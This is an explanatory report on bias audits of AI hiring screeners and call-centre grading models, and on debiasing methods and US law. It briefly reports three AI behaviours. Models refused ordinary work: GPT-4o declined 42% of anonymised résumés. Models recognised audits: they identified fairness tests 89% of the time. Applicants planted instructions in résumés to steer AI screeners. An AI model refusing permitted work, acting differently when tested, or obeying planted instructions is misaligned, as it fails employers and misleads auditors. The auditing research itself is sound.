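White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings. Non-White candidates' scores fell furthest under the second wording, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi therefore describe as penalising them, but the change only removed most of their advantage. An auditor would report a gap of 1.3 points between Black and White candidates using only the first set of advertisements, and almost no gap using only the second.

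In a similar experiment on gender, women's scores averaged 7.53 for jobs advertised in cooperative language and 6.72 for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive". Men's scores fell from 7.11 to 6.85, which could be due to chance.

### Ties, order and wording

Vohra and Ravikiran examined whether question format could explain the disagreements. They tested five models from 2026 on applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated each applicant from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The gap in interview decisions between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Black names had a slight advantage in hiring ratings (0.047 points), but it was not significant after correction. The test used only 12 basic profiles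 for each kind of decision, so it covered a much narrower range of applicants and jobs than Gao and colleagues' test.

The rankings are hard to interpret because the models saw the variants together. When the four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A tie could therefore mean that race had no effect on the model, that the model had recognised an audit, or that it had followed an instruction that allowed equal ranks.

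Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by varying the quality of the applications and balancing it across names, so that no single request looked like an audit. The models then described only 2% of requests as fairness tests, and still showed no significant effect of race. In Gao and colleagues' design, each request contains only one applicant, which avoids the most obvious sign of an audit.

A test that forbids ties can produce a different result from one that allows them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models pairs of equally qualified candidates. When the models had to choose one, they usually chose White men least often, although GPT-5 chose all groups about equally. When they could decline to choose, most still picked someone in more than 10% of pairs. An employer with one interview slot has to choose, so the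 forced test may be closer to real hiring, but it also turns a very weak preference into a decision.

The order of the résumés also affects the results. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's position in rankings by 0.11 places on average. This is about twice the largest demographic effect they measured in rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be chance. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found the opposite effect in four other models, which were much more likely to choose the stronger of two résumés if it came second. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose it less than half the time when it came first. Researchers can cancel out this effect by showing each pair in both orders, but it remains when an employer runs each comparison only once.

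The evidence is mixed on whether the wording of the request affects results. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Haozhe An, Rachel Rudinger and colleagues in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a request. Castleman and colleagues, however, got similar results from all three versions they tried. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, rewording a request changed Black applicants' ratings by 0.01 points. An earlier comparison had shown a drop of 0.32 points, but the Black names in that part of the test had been on weaker applications.

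### Whether the models pick better candidates

A paired test cannot detect poor judgment. A model that answered yes to every applicant would be useless for hiring but would produce no discordant pairs.

To measure judgment separately, Castleman and colleagues needed pairs of candidates in which one was clearly better. They started from 186 real job advertisements and had language models write résumés that met each job's requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, so that the better candidate in each pair had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

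When the candidates differed by one qualification, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the better-qualified candidate in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. When they differed by three, it did so in 99% of pairs. The table combines these results with the race gaps from Gao and colleagues for the four models in both studies.

| | Race gap in favour of Black names (Gao and colleagues) | Chose the better of two candidates one qualification apart (Castleman and colleagues) |
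|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 points | 64–67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 points | 66–73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 points | 50–59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 points (not significant) | 44–50% |

The model with the smallest race gap was also the least likely to choose the better candidate. It mostly failed by refusing to choose, which a recruiter could resolve, whereas Llama 3.1 8B usually failed by choosing the weaker candidate. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The comparison also overstates the models' accuracy, because the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average when anonymised real résumés replaced the artificial ones.

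Roy and colleagues tested 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and found that scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. For a software job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. The same model shortlisted every version every time when it had to answer yes or no.

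A yes-or-no test of this model could miss a bias that would still harm applicants if an employer ranked them by score. Roy and colleagues therefore compared both the scores and the decisions for surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with those for other surnames. They found no significant difference overall. Some pairs of scores differed widely, such as 55 and 78 for the same weakened résumé, but the researchers picked these out afterwards, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

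### From a bare prompt to a hiring product

In most of these tests, a model received a short instruction and one or more tidy résumés. A commercial product may also extract facts from a file, remove the name, apply the employer's own rules, combine several scores and pass a shortlist to a recruiter. Any of these steps can remove a bias or add one. Adding realistic details about an employer to the prompt can also reveal gaps that do not appear with a bare prompt.

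Some applicants hide instructions to AI screeners in their résumés. Roy and colleagues measured how much the system around a model affects whether these instructions work. Without safeguards, the instructions succeeded up to about 96% of the time. Clearly marking the résumé as material to be assessed, and stating who was allowed to change the rules, cut this to below 6%.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested something closer to a full product in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They built a system that organises résumés and ranks them against a job description, as many matching products do. They tested it with 100 artificial candidates for five jobs, adding cues such as gender, age or disability. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits they had set. Two ranking-based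 measures produced borderline warnings, but one of these was for the neutral version, which had no added cue, so a warning from that measure may be noise. The test was small, and its purpose was to demonstrate a method.

None of these studies tested a product that employers were using to select people. To do that, an auditor would have to submit pairs of résumés through the product, with the employer's job advertisements, settings and threshold. If changing only the name consistently shifted decisions in one direction, the product would depend on that cue, regardless of what tests of the underlying model had found. The auditor would still need performance records to know whether the people selected went on to do the job well.

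## Evidence from call-centre monitoring

Language models also grade people who already have a job. In a call centre, a trained evaluator traditionally listens to a small sample of each agent's calls and fills in a checklist of questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, report that the sample is usually less than 5% of calls. Newer software can transcribe every call, answer the checklist and write coaching notes, which tell agents what they did well and what to improve. The results can affect pay and promotion.

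Companies adopt call-centre monitoring software partly because they expect it to be more objective than a supervisor. There is much less evidence on whether it is than there is for hiring software, and most of the call-centre evidence covers only one stage of the process.

### From a recorded call to a score

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues quote parts of a call in which an agent named Monica helps a customer who seems to have paid a scammer. Monica explains that the company can't cancel the payment, so the customer will have to ask the recipient to return the money.

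Software first turns the recording into text. Part of Monica's explanation appears as "is soon unable able to cancel our refund". Neither a reader nor a model given only the text can determine whether Monica spoke unclearly or the software transcribed her incorrectly. If the software makes more errors with some accents than others, agents with those accents will seem less clear than they were. Some products also estimate emotion from the agent's voice or words, and these estimates can be wrong in similar ways.

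A language model then receives the transcript, a checklist question and instructions for answering it. One question is whether the customer had a positive experience with the agent, and the answer must be "no" if the customer was clearly dissatisfied or frustrated. A customer who is hostile to Monica because of her accent could therefore lower her score, even if the model itself ignores who she is. Another question is whether the agent matched the customer's tone, and scripted or overly formal speech counts against the agent. That may disadvantage people who learned English as a second language.

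Finally, the model writes the coaching notes, and a supervisor decides what to do about them. If the software uses old notes when it grades the next call, one supervisor's opinion can affect many later scores.

### Transcription errors

The standard measure of transcription quality is the word error rate. It compares the software's transcript with a careful human one and counts the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), as a share of the N words in the human transcript:

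WER = (S + D + I) / N

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on interviews with Black and White Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain it. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the software got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of short samples from Black speakers, compared with under 2% from White speakers.

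Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports an average error rate of about 4.4% for the best systems, with roughly 2% for speech read aloud and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech.

But average accuracy can improve without narrowing the gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the system that did best on Vietnamese English still had a gap of 10 points.

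These figures describe the worst-served accent in each set and include some weak older systems, so the typical gap for a current product is probably smaller. Metzger and colleagues suggest that the problem lasts because developers often don't test for it. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported for these systems considered accent diversity at all, so a new version can get worse for some accents without its developers noticing.

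*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) comes closer to call-centre conditions, testing recent models on 129 hours of role-played calls between agents and customers in 14 English accents. Even models with good average results performed much worse on some accents than on others.

Speech recognition has particular trouble with names and numbers. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which covers African accents, most models had error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands. Call-centre checklists often depend on such details. For example, one question in the study by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues is whether the agent revealed a customer's name or date of birth before the customer had given it. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier research in which speech recognition made more errors with elderly people's voices and did significantly worse with speech disorders such as dysarthria.

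Transcription errors could affect an agent's score. Suppose an agent has to say a particular five-word phrase, and the software has the same independent chance of getting each word wrong. If that chance is 5%, the software transcribes the whole phrase correctly 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If it is 15%, the software does so 44% of the time. The effect on scores should be smaller than this, because a language model can often work out the phrase from a faulty transcript. None of these speech-recognition studies measured how the errors affected agents' scores.

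According to the Communications Workers of America union, Jeanna Schow, a call-centre worker with 23 years of experience in the industry, told US senators and their staff that monitoring tools had introduced bias against workers by failing to recognise certain pronunciations and speech styles. This is one person's account and doesn't establish how often it happens.

Surveys give reasons to worry about automated monitoring in general, but they add little evidence that it treats groups differently. In a statement about a survey of nearly 3,000 call-centre workers in the same union, Salaam reports that majorities work with many kinds of AI tools, including evaluation tools. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes a survey that linked more intense automated monitoring to anxiety, injuries and an unsafe pace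 of work.

Some companies sell software that changes an agent's accent during a call. This might reduce transcription errors if the employer transcribes the altered audio rather than the agent's original voice. An employer could check by transcribing both versions of the same calls and comparing the resulting scores. Even if the scores improved, agents might reasonably object to having their accents changed to get a fair score.

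### Emotion scoring

Mislabelling an agent's emotion can do the agent more harm than mishearing a word, because "angry" is itself a criticism. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested software that labels emotions in text. The researchers collected ratings of 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area. For tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English, they used only ratings from African Americans fluent in that dialect. SpanEmo, a popular model, mislabelled as angry 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in the African American dialect.

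This is a large case of unequal error. But the model's input was tweets, and agents probably use fewer features of the dialect at work than on social media, so the gap in call scores could be much smaller.

*Emo-bias* (2024) found that models that judge emotion from the voice were more accurate for women than for men overall, with substantial gaps for individual emotions. The gaps depended heavily on the mix of recordings used in the last stage of training, and little on the underlying general-purpose speech model. Two products built on the same speech model could therefore have quite different gaps.

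A tool that detects irritation more reliably in women's voices will flag a larger share of irritated women than of irritated men, so its higher accuracy for women doesn't necessarily give them higher scores.

### A paired test of 18 models

Mayilvaghanan and two colleagues studied the next stage, in which a language model grades the transcript. All three worked at Observe.AI, which sells software of this kind. They tested 18 general-purpose language models on 3,000 real calls from 12 industries, averaging about 20 minutes each. Observe.AI's own speech recognition had transcribed the calls, with a word error rate of 11.2%.

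The researchers made altered versions of each transcript, changing one of 13 attributes at a time. Four were aspects of the agent's identity: gender, ethnicity, religion and disability. Five were background information that a model might receive with a call: the agent's past scores, earlier coaching notes, the agent's role and length of service, the type of customer, and incidental details such as the weather. The other four were directness, politeness, formality and emotional warmth. For ethnicity and religion, they tried both changing only the name and adding expressions such as "Inshallah" or "God bless".

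Each model answered yes-or-no questions from a set of 30 that call centres use. It also gave three scores from 0 to 100, one for its confidence in the answer and two for the agent's strengths and need for improvement. The researchers then compared the answers and scores within each pair of versions. The counterfactual flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changed:

flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs

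If an attribute has more than two values, every combination counts as a pair, so the six ethnic groups in the study give 15 pairs for each transcript. The mean absolute score difference does the same for scores. If s and s′ are the scores for the two versions in a pair, and there are M pairs, it is

mean absolute score difference = (|s₁ − s₁′| + |s₂ − s₂′| + … + |s_M − s_M′|) / M

The flip rate, averaged over all attributes, ranged from 5.4% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how the rate varied by attribute. Its first row gives the rate when a model graded the same transcript twice.

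| What changed | Flip rate, average of the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name suggesting religion | 6.3% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Past scores | 9.0% |
| Name and expressions suggesting religion | 9.2% |
| Type of customer | 9.6% |
| Name and expressions suggesting ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4% |

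The 16.4% comes from coaching notes, although the paper's abstract attributes it to information about past performance in general. Past scores had a much smaller effect. Coaching notes also moved the improvement score by an average of 25.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.5 points for a change of gender. An employer could avoid this problem by leaving old coaching notes out of the request.

Larger models in the same family usually had lower flip rates, but a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its flip rate. Four models that agreed with human annotators on 79% to 83% of answers had flip rates from 6.3% to 10.9%.

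The ranking of models may also depend on the calls used. The researchers repeated the test with eight models on 1,200 artificial transcripts. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the lowest flip rate on real calls, averaged about 9.8% across the attributes. The older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged about 5.8%, compared with 10.6% on real calls. An employer choosing a model would therefore learn more from testing models on its own calls than from a published ranking.

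Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told eight of the models to ignore identity, background information and style, and to rely only on evidence in the transcript. The change in flip rate ranged from a drop of 4.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, with an average drop of about 2.4. Part of this drop may not come from greater fairness, because the instructions also told models to answer "no" whenever the transcript lacked explicit evidence, which could settle many borderline cases the same way. The researchers report no accuracy figures for the models under these instructions, so it is unknown whether accuracy fell.

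### What a flip rate hides

A flip rate measures how often answers change, but not which version did better. Suppose a model grades 1,000 pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the agent has a man's or a woman's name, and 80 answers flip, a rate of 8%. If 40 flips favour the man and 40 favour the woman, the model is inconsistent, but neither group does worse on average. If 65 favour the man and 15 favour the woman, women pass 5 percentage points less often than men. McNemar's statistic is close to zero in the first case and about 30 in the second, where the 5% significance threshold is 3.84.

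The score difference has the same limitation. If a woman's name raises one score by 4 points and lowers another by 4, the mean absolute difference is 4, just as it would be if both scores fell by 4.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues do not report the direction of the flips by group. Their results show that changing the transcript changes the grades, but not whether the models grade women, Muslims or Black agents more harshly than others. These figures would be easy to add, because the answers used to calculate a flip rate also show the direction of each flip.

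The study includes a baseline of repeat runs on identical transcripts, which rules out pure randomness as the explanation for some models' changed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer 1.3% of the time on identical transcripts and 5.4% of the time on altered ones. DeepSeek-R1's figures were 9.0% and 10.9%, so most of its changes could be noise. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer on identical transcripts but did so in 10.6% of altered pairs. The study describes such models as "deterministic but biased".

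The baseline is not enough to support that conclusion. A model that gives the same answer whenever it sees the same text can still change its answer on a borderline call after a small, harmless edit. A better baseline would replace one White man's name with another's. If that produced as many flips as replacing it with a Black man's name, the flips would be a sign of sensitivity to small edits rather than racial bias.

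Some of the edits also changed more than the intended attribute. In one gender edit, "Michael" became "Priya", which also suggests a different ethnicity. To make Monica sound White, the software renamed her Barbara Baker, had her greet the customer with "howdy folks", and made her call the scam a "dime a dozen" story. A fair grader might mark down any agent for such language as unprofessional. For disability, the software added an exchange in which the agent asked the customer for patience. The flip rates for names alone are easier to interpret than those for added expressions.

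The style results have a similar problem. The study treats formality and warmth as irrelevant to every answer, but some of its questions are about tone. If an agent becomes much more formal, a model that changes its answer to "Did the agent match the customer's tone?" may be following the checklist correctly.

The test also can't detect bias in speech recognition or the effect of customers treating some agents worse than others. Both versions of a call start from the same transcript, so they share any transcription errors caused by an agent's accent and any effects of how the customer treated the agent.

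### Whether scoring every call removes favouritism

A supervisor who reviews only a few calls can choose good ones for a friend and bad ones for someone they dislike. Software that scores every call removes that choice, and it also removes sampling error. Suppose an agent takes 400 calls a month and passes a checklist item in 80% of them, and a supervisor reviews 20 calls chosen at random. Even if the supervisor grades each one perfectly, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so two equally good agents can easily get very different scores.

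But grading more calls doesn't reduce a bias that runs in one direction. With the 65-to-15 split described above, a woman would lose about 20 passes in 400 calls compared with a man who did the same work. In a sample of 20 calls, chance would often hide a gap at this rate. With every call scored, the gap would appear month after month, and could decide who gets a bonus if agents' true scores are close.

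A supervisor can still show favouritism after the software has scored the agents, by excusing one agent's low score and disciplining another for the same score.

No published study appears to have directly tested the claim that software grades more fairly than supervisors. A direct test would have software and human graders score the same calls, then compare the gaps in scores between groups of agents. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues mention evaluator bias as a weakness of manual review but don't measure it. They used human graders only to produce the correct answers, taking the majority view of three trained annotators. If the annotators shared a bias, a model that copied it would count as accurate.

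*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously, though from a different field. It compared how five language-model systems and three people sorted messages from school educators into categories. An expert who didn't know which interpretations were the AI's preferred the human ones 51.5% of the time and the AI ones 48.5%. For several categories, the people agreed with one another but the expert preferred the AI's interpretation.

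The closest comparison of AI and human graders on demographic gaps is still Avery and colleagues' experiment with recorded job interviews, in which a tool that scored only transcripts rated women and minority applicants higher than recruiters did. Call grading might give a similar result, since a transcript also leaves out the agent's voice. But call-centre agents, unlike interviewees, may face hostile customers, and supervisors usually know the person they are grading, which the recruiters did not. A direct test would need calls that both software and supervisors had graded, a record of each agent's demographic group, and a measure of quality that depends on neither grader, such as whether the customer had to call again about the same problem.

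## Trials of methods for removing bias

A developer who finds bias in a hiring model can change its inputs, its training data, the training method, or how an employer uses its scores. Researchers have tested all four approaches. Most methods reduce the bias they target, but several leave another kind of bias in place or make it worse. US law also bars employers from adjusting score thresholds by race or sex.

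### Hiding names and group labels

A program can delete names, photographs and stated gender before a model receives an application. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this method on five language models. They submitted each of 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format for two jobs, under 12 men's and 12 women's names. With the names visible, the versions with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale.

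A filter then replaced every name with a placeholder, and the gap almost disappeared. This was inevitable because the men's and women's versions were now identical. The trial shows that the filter caught every name, but not whether a real résumé reveals the applicant's gender in other ways. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés with placeholders, so the researchers had to leave it out of this comparison.

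Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied the bias that can remain after names are removed from résumés. They had a language model write a neutral résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding lines about languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, while keeping qualifications and experience the same. The added lines suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. For example, speaking Mandarin and Hokkien suggested a Chinese applicant, and volunteering at a mosque suggested a Malay one. Being in a robotics club suggested a man, and baking pastries suggested a woman.

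The researchers removed these lines one at a time and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to guess each applicant's group. The table gives its F1 score, which combines how many members of a group the model finds with how often its guesses are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Lines on the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
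| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Gemini could infer ethnicity from the languages line alone, and it inferred gender from the other lines together. Deleting the languages line might not hide ethnicity, though. The researchers always removed that line last, so they never tested whether Gemini could infer ethnicity from mosque volunteering alone.

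The extra lines also changed decisions, helping every group but not equally. Eighteen models compared each version with the neutral résumé, without these lines. With ties counted as half a win, the Chinese versions won 63% of comparisons, the Caucasian versions 60%, the Malay versions 59% and the Indian versions 58%. The gap between the most and least successful of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points per model. When the models scored résumés separately, the gap in how often groups reached the top score for a job was similar, at 6.3 points.

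Some of these details might matter for a job, since a robotics club could indicate technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons on four models, using résumés that differed only in the languages they listed. The Chinese version did best in all four models, but its lead over the worst-placed version ranged from less than 1 point to 13 points. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but a recruiter in a country where about three quarters of residents are Chinese might reasonably value Mandarin. The researchers also deliberately chose obvious stereotypes, so real résumés may reveal less.

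In another test, the models had to give a rationale of two or three sentences before each answer. The average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in scoring. But the gap grew in only nine of the 18 models in comparisons and ten in scoring, so the rise could be due to chance. Asking for reasons didn't reliably reduce bias, but there is little evidence that it makes bias worse.

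An employer can hide group labels from a model without deleting them. Someone has to keep the labels in a separate file, because nobody can calculate each group's selection rate without them.

### Changing the data or the target

If past decisions favoured one group, a developer can rebalance the records before training a model on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with 2,501 applicants for service jobs in the United States (*Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, 2023). The employer had passed 60% of White applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants to the next stage. The researchers duplicated the records of successful Black and Hispanic applicants until all three groups had the same pass rate, then trained models on the result.

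The effect was small. In the most accurate type of model, the impact ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for Black applicants and from 0.61 to 0.65 for Hispanic applicants, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. Adding copies until the minority pass rates were 40% higher than the White rate still left the ratio for all non-White applicants combined just below 0.8. Race is not an input to the model, so the model probably learns from the copies mostly about qualities that successful applicants of every group share. Accuracy here means agreement with the employer's past decisions, so a less accurate model would not necessarily choose worse employees.

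When bias comes from the label a model is trained to predict, changing the label can do more than rebalancing the data. One health-care algorithm was biased because it predicted patients' costs as a measure of their need, and rebalancing the patients in its training data would not have corrected that.

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) makes a theoretical case against training an algorithm to predict hiring managers' ratings. In the paper's model, an algorithm draws up a shortlist with equal numbers from each group, and a manager chooses from it. If two algorithms predict quality equally well, the firm should use the one that agrees less with the manager, because it adds more information to the manager's own assessment. An algorithm trained to imitate the manager adds the least. Under the paper's assumptions, choosing the algorithm that agrees less improves both diversity and the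 expected quality of hires.

### Penalising gaps during training

Ordinary training rewards accuracy and ignores gaps between groups, but a developer can add a penalty that grows with the gap. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) tested such a penalty in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, using recorded interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation. All five authors worked for HireVue, which sells interview software. Performance ratings existed for 13,518 people the organisation had hired, and Black instructors' ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below White instructors'. The model learned to predict the ratings from 16,285 features of the interview transcripts, mostly individual words.

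Training looked for the model with the lowest total cost:

total cost = prediction error + α × (sum of squared weights) + β × (sum of squared group gaps)

The α term is routine and discourages extreme weights. A group gap is the difference between a group's average score and the overall average. If one group averages 2.4, another averages 2.0 and the overall average is 2.3, the sum of squared gaps is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily the gaps count. The model requires each person's group only during training.

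For comparison, the researchers also tried removing features in batches, starting with those that added most to the gaps relative to how much they helped prediction. The last column of the table converts each score gap into an impact ratio, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups and that half of White applicants pass.

| | Correlation with ratings | Black–White gap (standard deviations) | Implied impact ratio |
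|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 4,000 features removed | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The strongest penalty nearly closed the gap and lost less accuracy than removing features did. After features are removed, training still rewards the model for reproducing the gap with those that remain, but the penalty takes away that reward. *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025) retested the penalty in simulations and six real assessment settings. Scoring with the penalty often predicted performance about as well as traditional scoring methods, with less risk of adverse impact.

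The HireVue trial's data has two weaknesses. Software inferred each applicant's race from their name and a video image, with a reported accuracy of 87%, and the ratings cover only people who were hired.

It is also unclear whether the corrected scores are fairer. Under the strongest penalty, Black instructors had ratings about 0.42 standard deviations lower than White instructors with the same score, compared with 0.13 without the penalty. The penalty corrected some bias if the raters had marked Black instructors down unfairly, but it introduced an error if the ratings were right.

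Zhang and colleagues proved that a constraint of this kind almost always makes the same score mean different things for different groups. If a model can't use race directly, the best way to reach a required impact ratio is to rank applicants by

expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

The model uses the application to estimate each applicant's rating and probability of being Black, then adds λ times the probability to the rating. λ is zero if an ordinary model already meets the required ratio, and otherwise has to be large enough to reach it. Suppose one applicant has an expected rating of 3.6 and a 20% estimated probability of being Black, while another has 3.5 and 60%. With λ at 0.5, their totals are 3.7 and 3.8, so the second applicant moves ahead despite the lower expected rating. Because the probabilities are only estimates, the applicant who loses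 the place may be the one who is Black.

In one set of simulations, once the required ratio reached 0.7, more than 20% of the Black applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected lost their places to others. Raising the required ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 also lowered the correlation with performance from 0.48 to 0.37. This loss was larger than in the HireVue trial, perhaps because each simulated applicant had only five test scores, which left fewer ways to close the gap during training.

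### Choosing among equally accurate models

Training involves chance, such as the random order of the examples, so repeating it produces a slightly different model each time. Some of these models are equally accurate but have different outcome gaps between groups.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of them capable. One model rejects 5 capable people and accepts 15 who are not capable in group A, and rejects 15 capable people and accepts 5 who are not in group B. It therefore accepts 60 people from A and 40 from B, an impact ratio of 0.67. A second model rejects 10 capable people and accepts 10 who are not capable in each group, so it accepts 50 people from each and has an impact ratio of 1. Both models are right 80% of the time.

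A developer can therefore train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, developers can almost always find a less discriminatory model that is as accurate as their current one, although finding the least discriminatory one is hard. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that various federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory models.

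The search for an alternative with a smaller gap in outcomes matters in US disparate-impact cases. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that these cases have three steps. First, the plaintiff shows a gap in outcomes. The employer then defends the practice as job-related. The plaintiff can still win by proving that an alternative would have served the employer's purpose with a smaller gap. If courts accept the Justice Department's 2026 opinion against liability for unequal effects alone, this legal reason to search would largely disappear.

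*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a firm stop searching when the expected benefit of one more model is less than the cost of training it. The rule responds to critics who object that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. If training costs $200 and the firm values each percentage point off the gap at $10,000, it stops when it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points. The firm can't know the expected reduction in advance, so the method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far.

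On credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. The search therefore takes little computing, but the shrinking gains also limit what a firm can achieve by retraining alone. If every run uses the same biased labels, the best of 60 models may still have a large gap.

### Adjusting thresholds

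A developer can also leave the model alone and change the score that applicants need. In the next example, applicants with the same score are equally likely to be capable, whichever of the two groups they belong to.

| Score | Chance of being capable | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 90% | 30 | 20 |
| 70–79 | 70% | 30 | 20 |
| 60–69 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
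| Below 60 | 20% | 20 | 40 |

With a threshold of 70 for everyone, the employer accepts 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 60 for group B alone eliminates the difference.

| | Group A, threshold 70 | Group B, threshold 70 | Group B, threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Capable applicants rejected | 14 of 62 (23%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
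| Other applicants accepted | 12 of 38 (32%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The number of mistakes in group B stays at 26. Half of the 20 additional people accepted are capable, so the change replaces ten mistaken rejections with ten mistaken acceptances. Before the change, capable applicants from group B were more likely to be rejected than those from group A, and afterwards they are less likely.

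The 20 people from group A who scored between 60 and 69 still fail, although they are as likely to be capable as the people from group B whom the employer now accepts. Lowering the threshold to 60 for everyone would avoid this, but the employer would then accept 80 people from group A and 60 from group B, and the impact ratio would rise only to 0.75.

### What US law allows

US law forbids separate thresholds by race or sex in hiring. The ban was a response to the way the US Employment Service scored an aptitude test. The service referred job seekers to employers partly on the basis of this test. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, it converted scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and other. A Black applicant who did better than 80% of Black test-takers ranked the same as a White applicant who did better than 80%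 of the "other" group, even if their raw scores differed.

In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress barred employers from adjusting applicants' scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs or altering results in any other way because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). A broader ban on refusing to hire someone for any of these reasons dates from 1964 (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*).

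The dispute is over what else counts as altering results. In *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), the Wisconsin attorney general examined whether the new ban covered the state's "expanded certification" of job candidates. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a Portland State University course outline, calls the ban "open to interpretation" and says employers may consider group membership if this makes a test more accurate without increasing adverse impact. That reading is hard to reconcile with the statute's wording, which makes no exception for accuracy.

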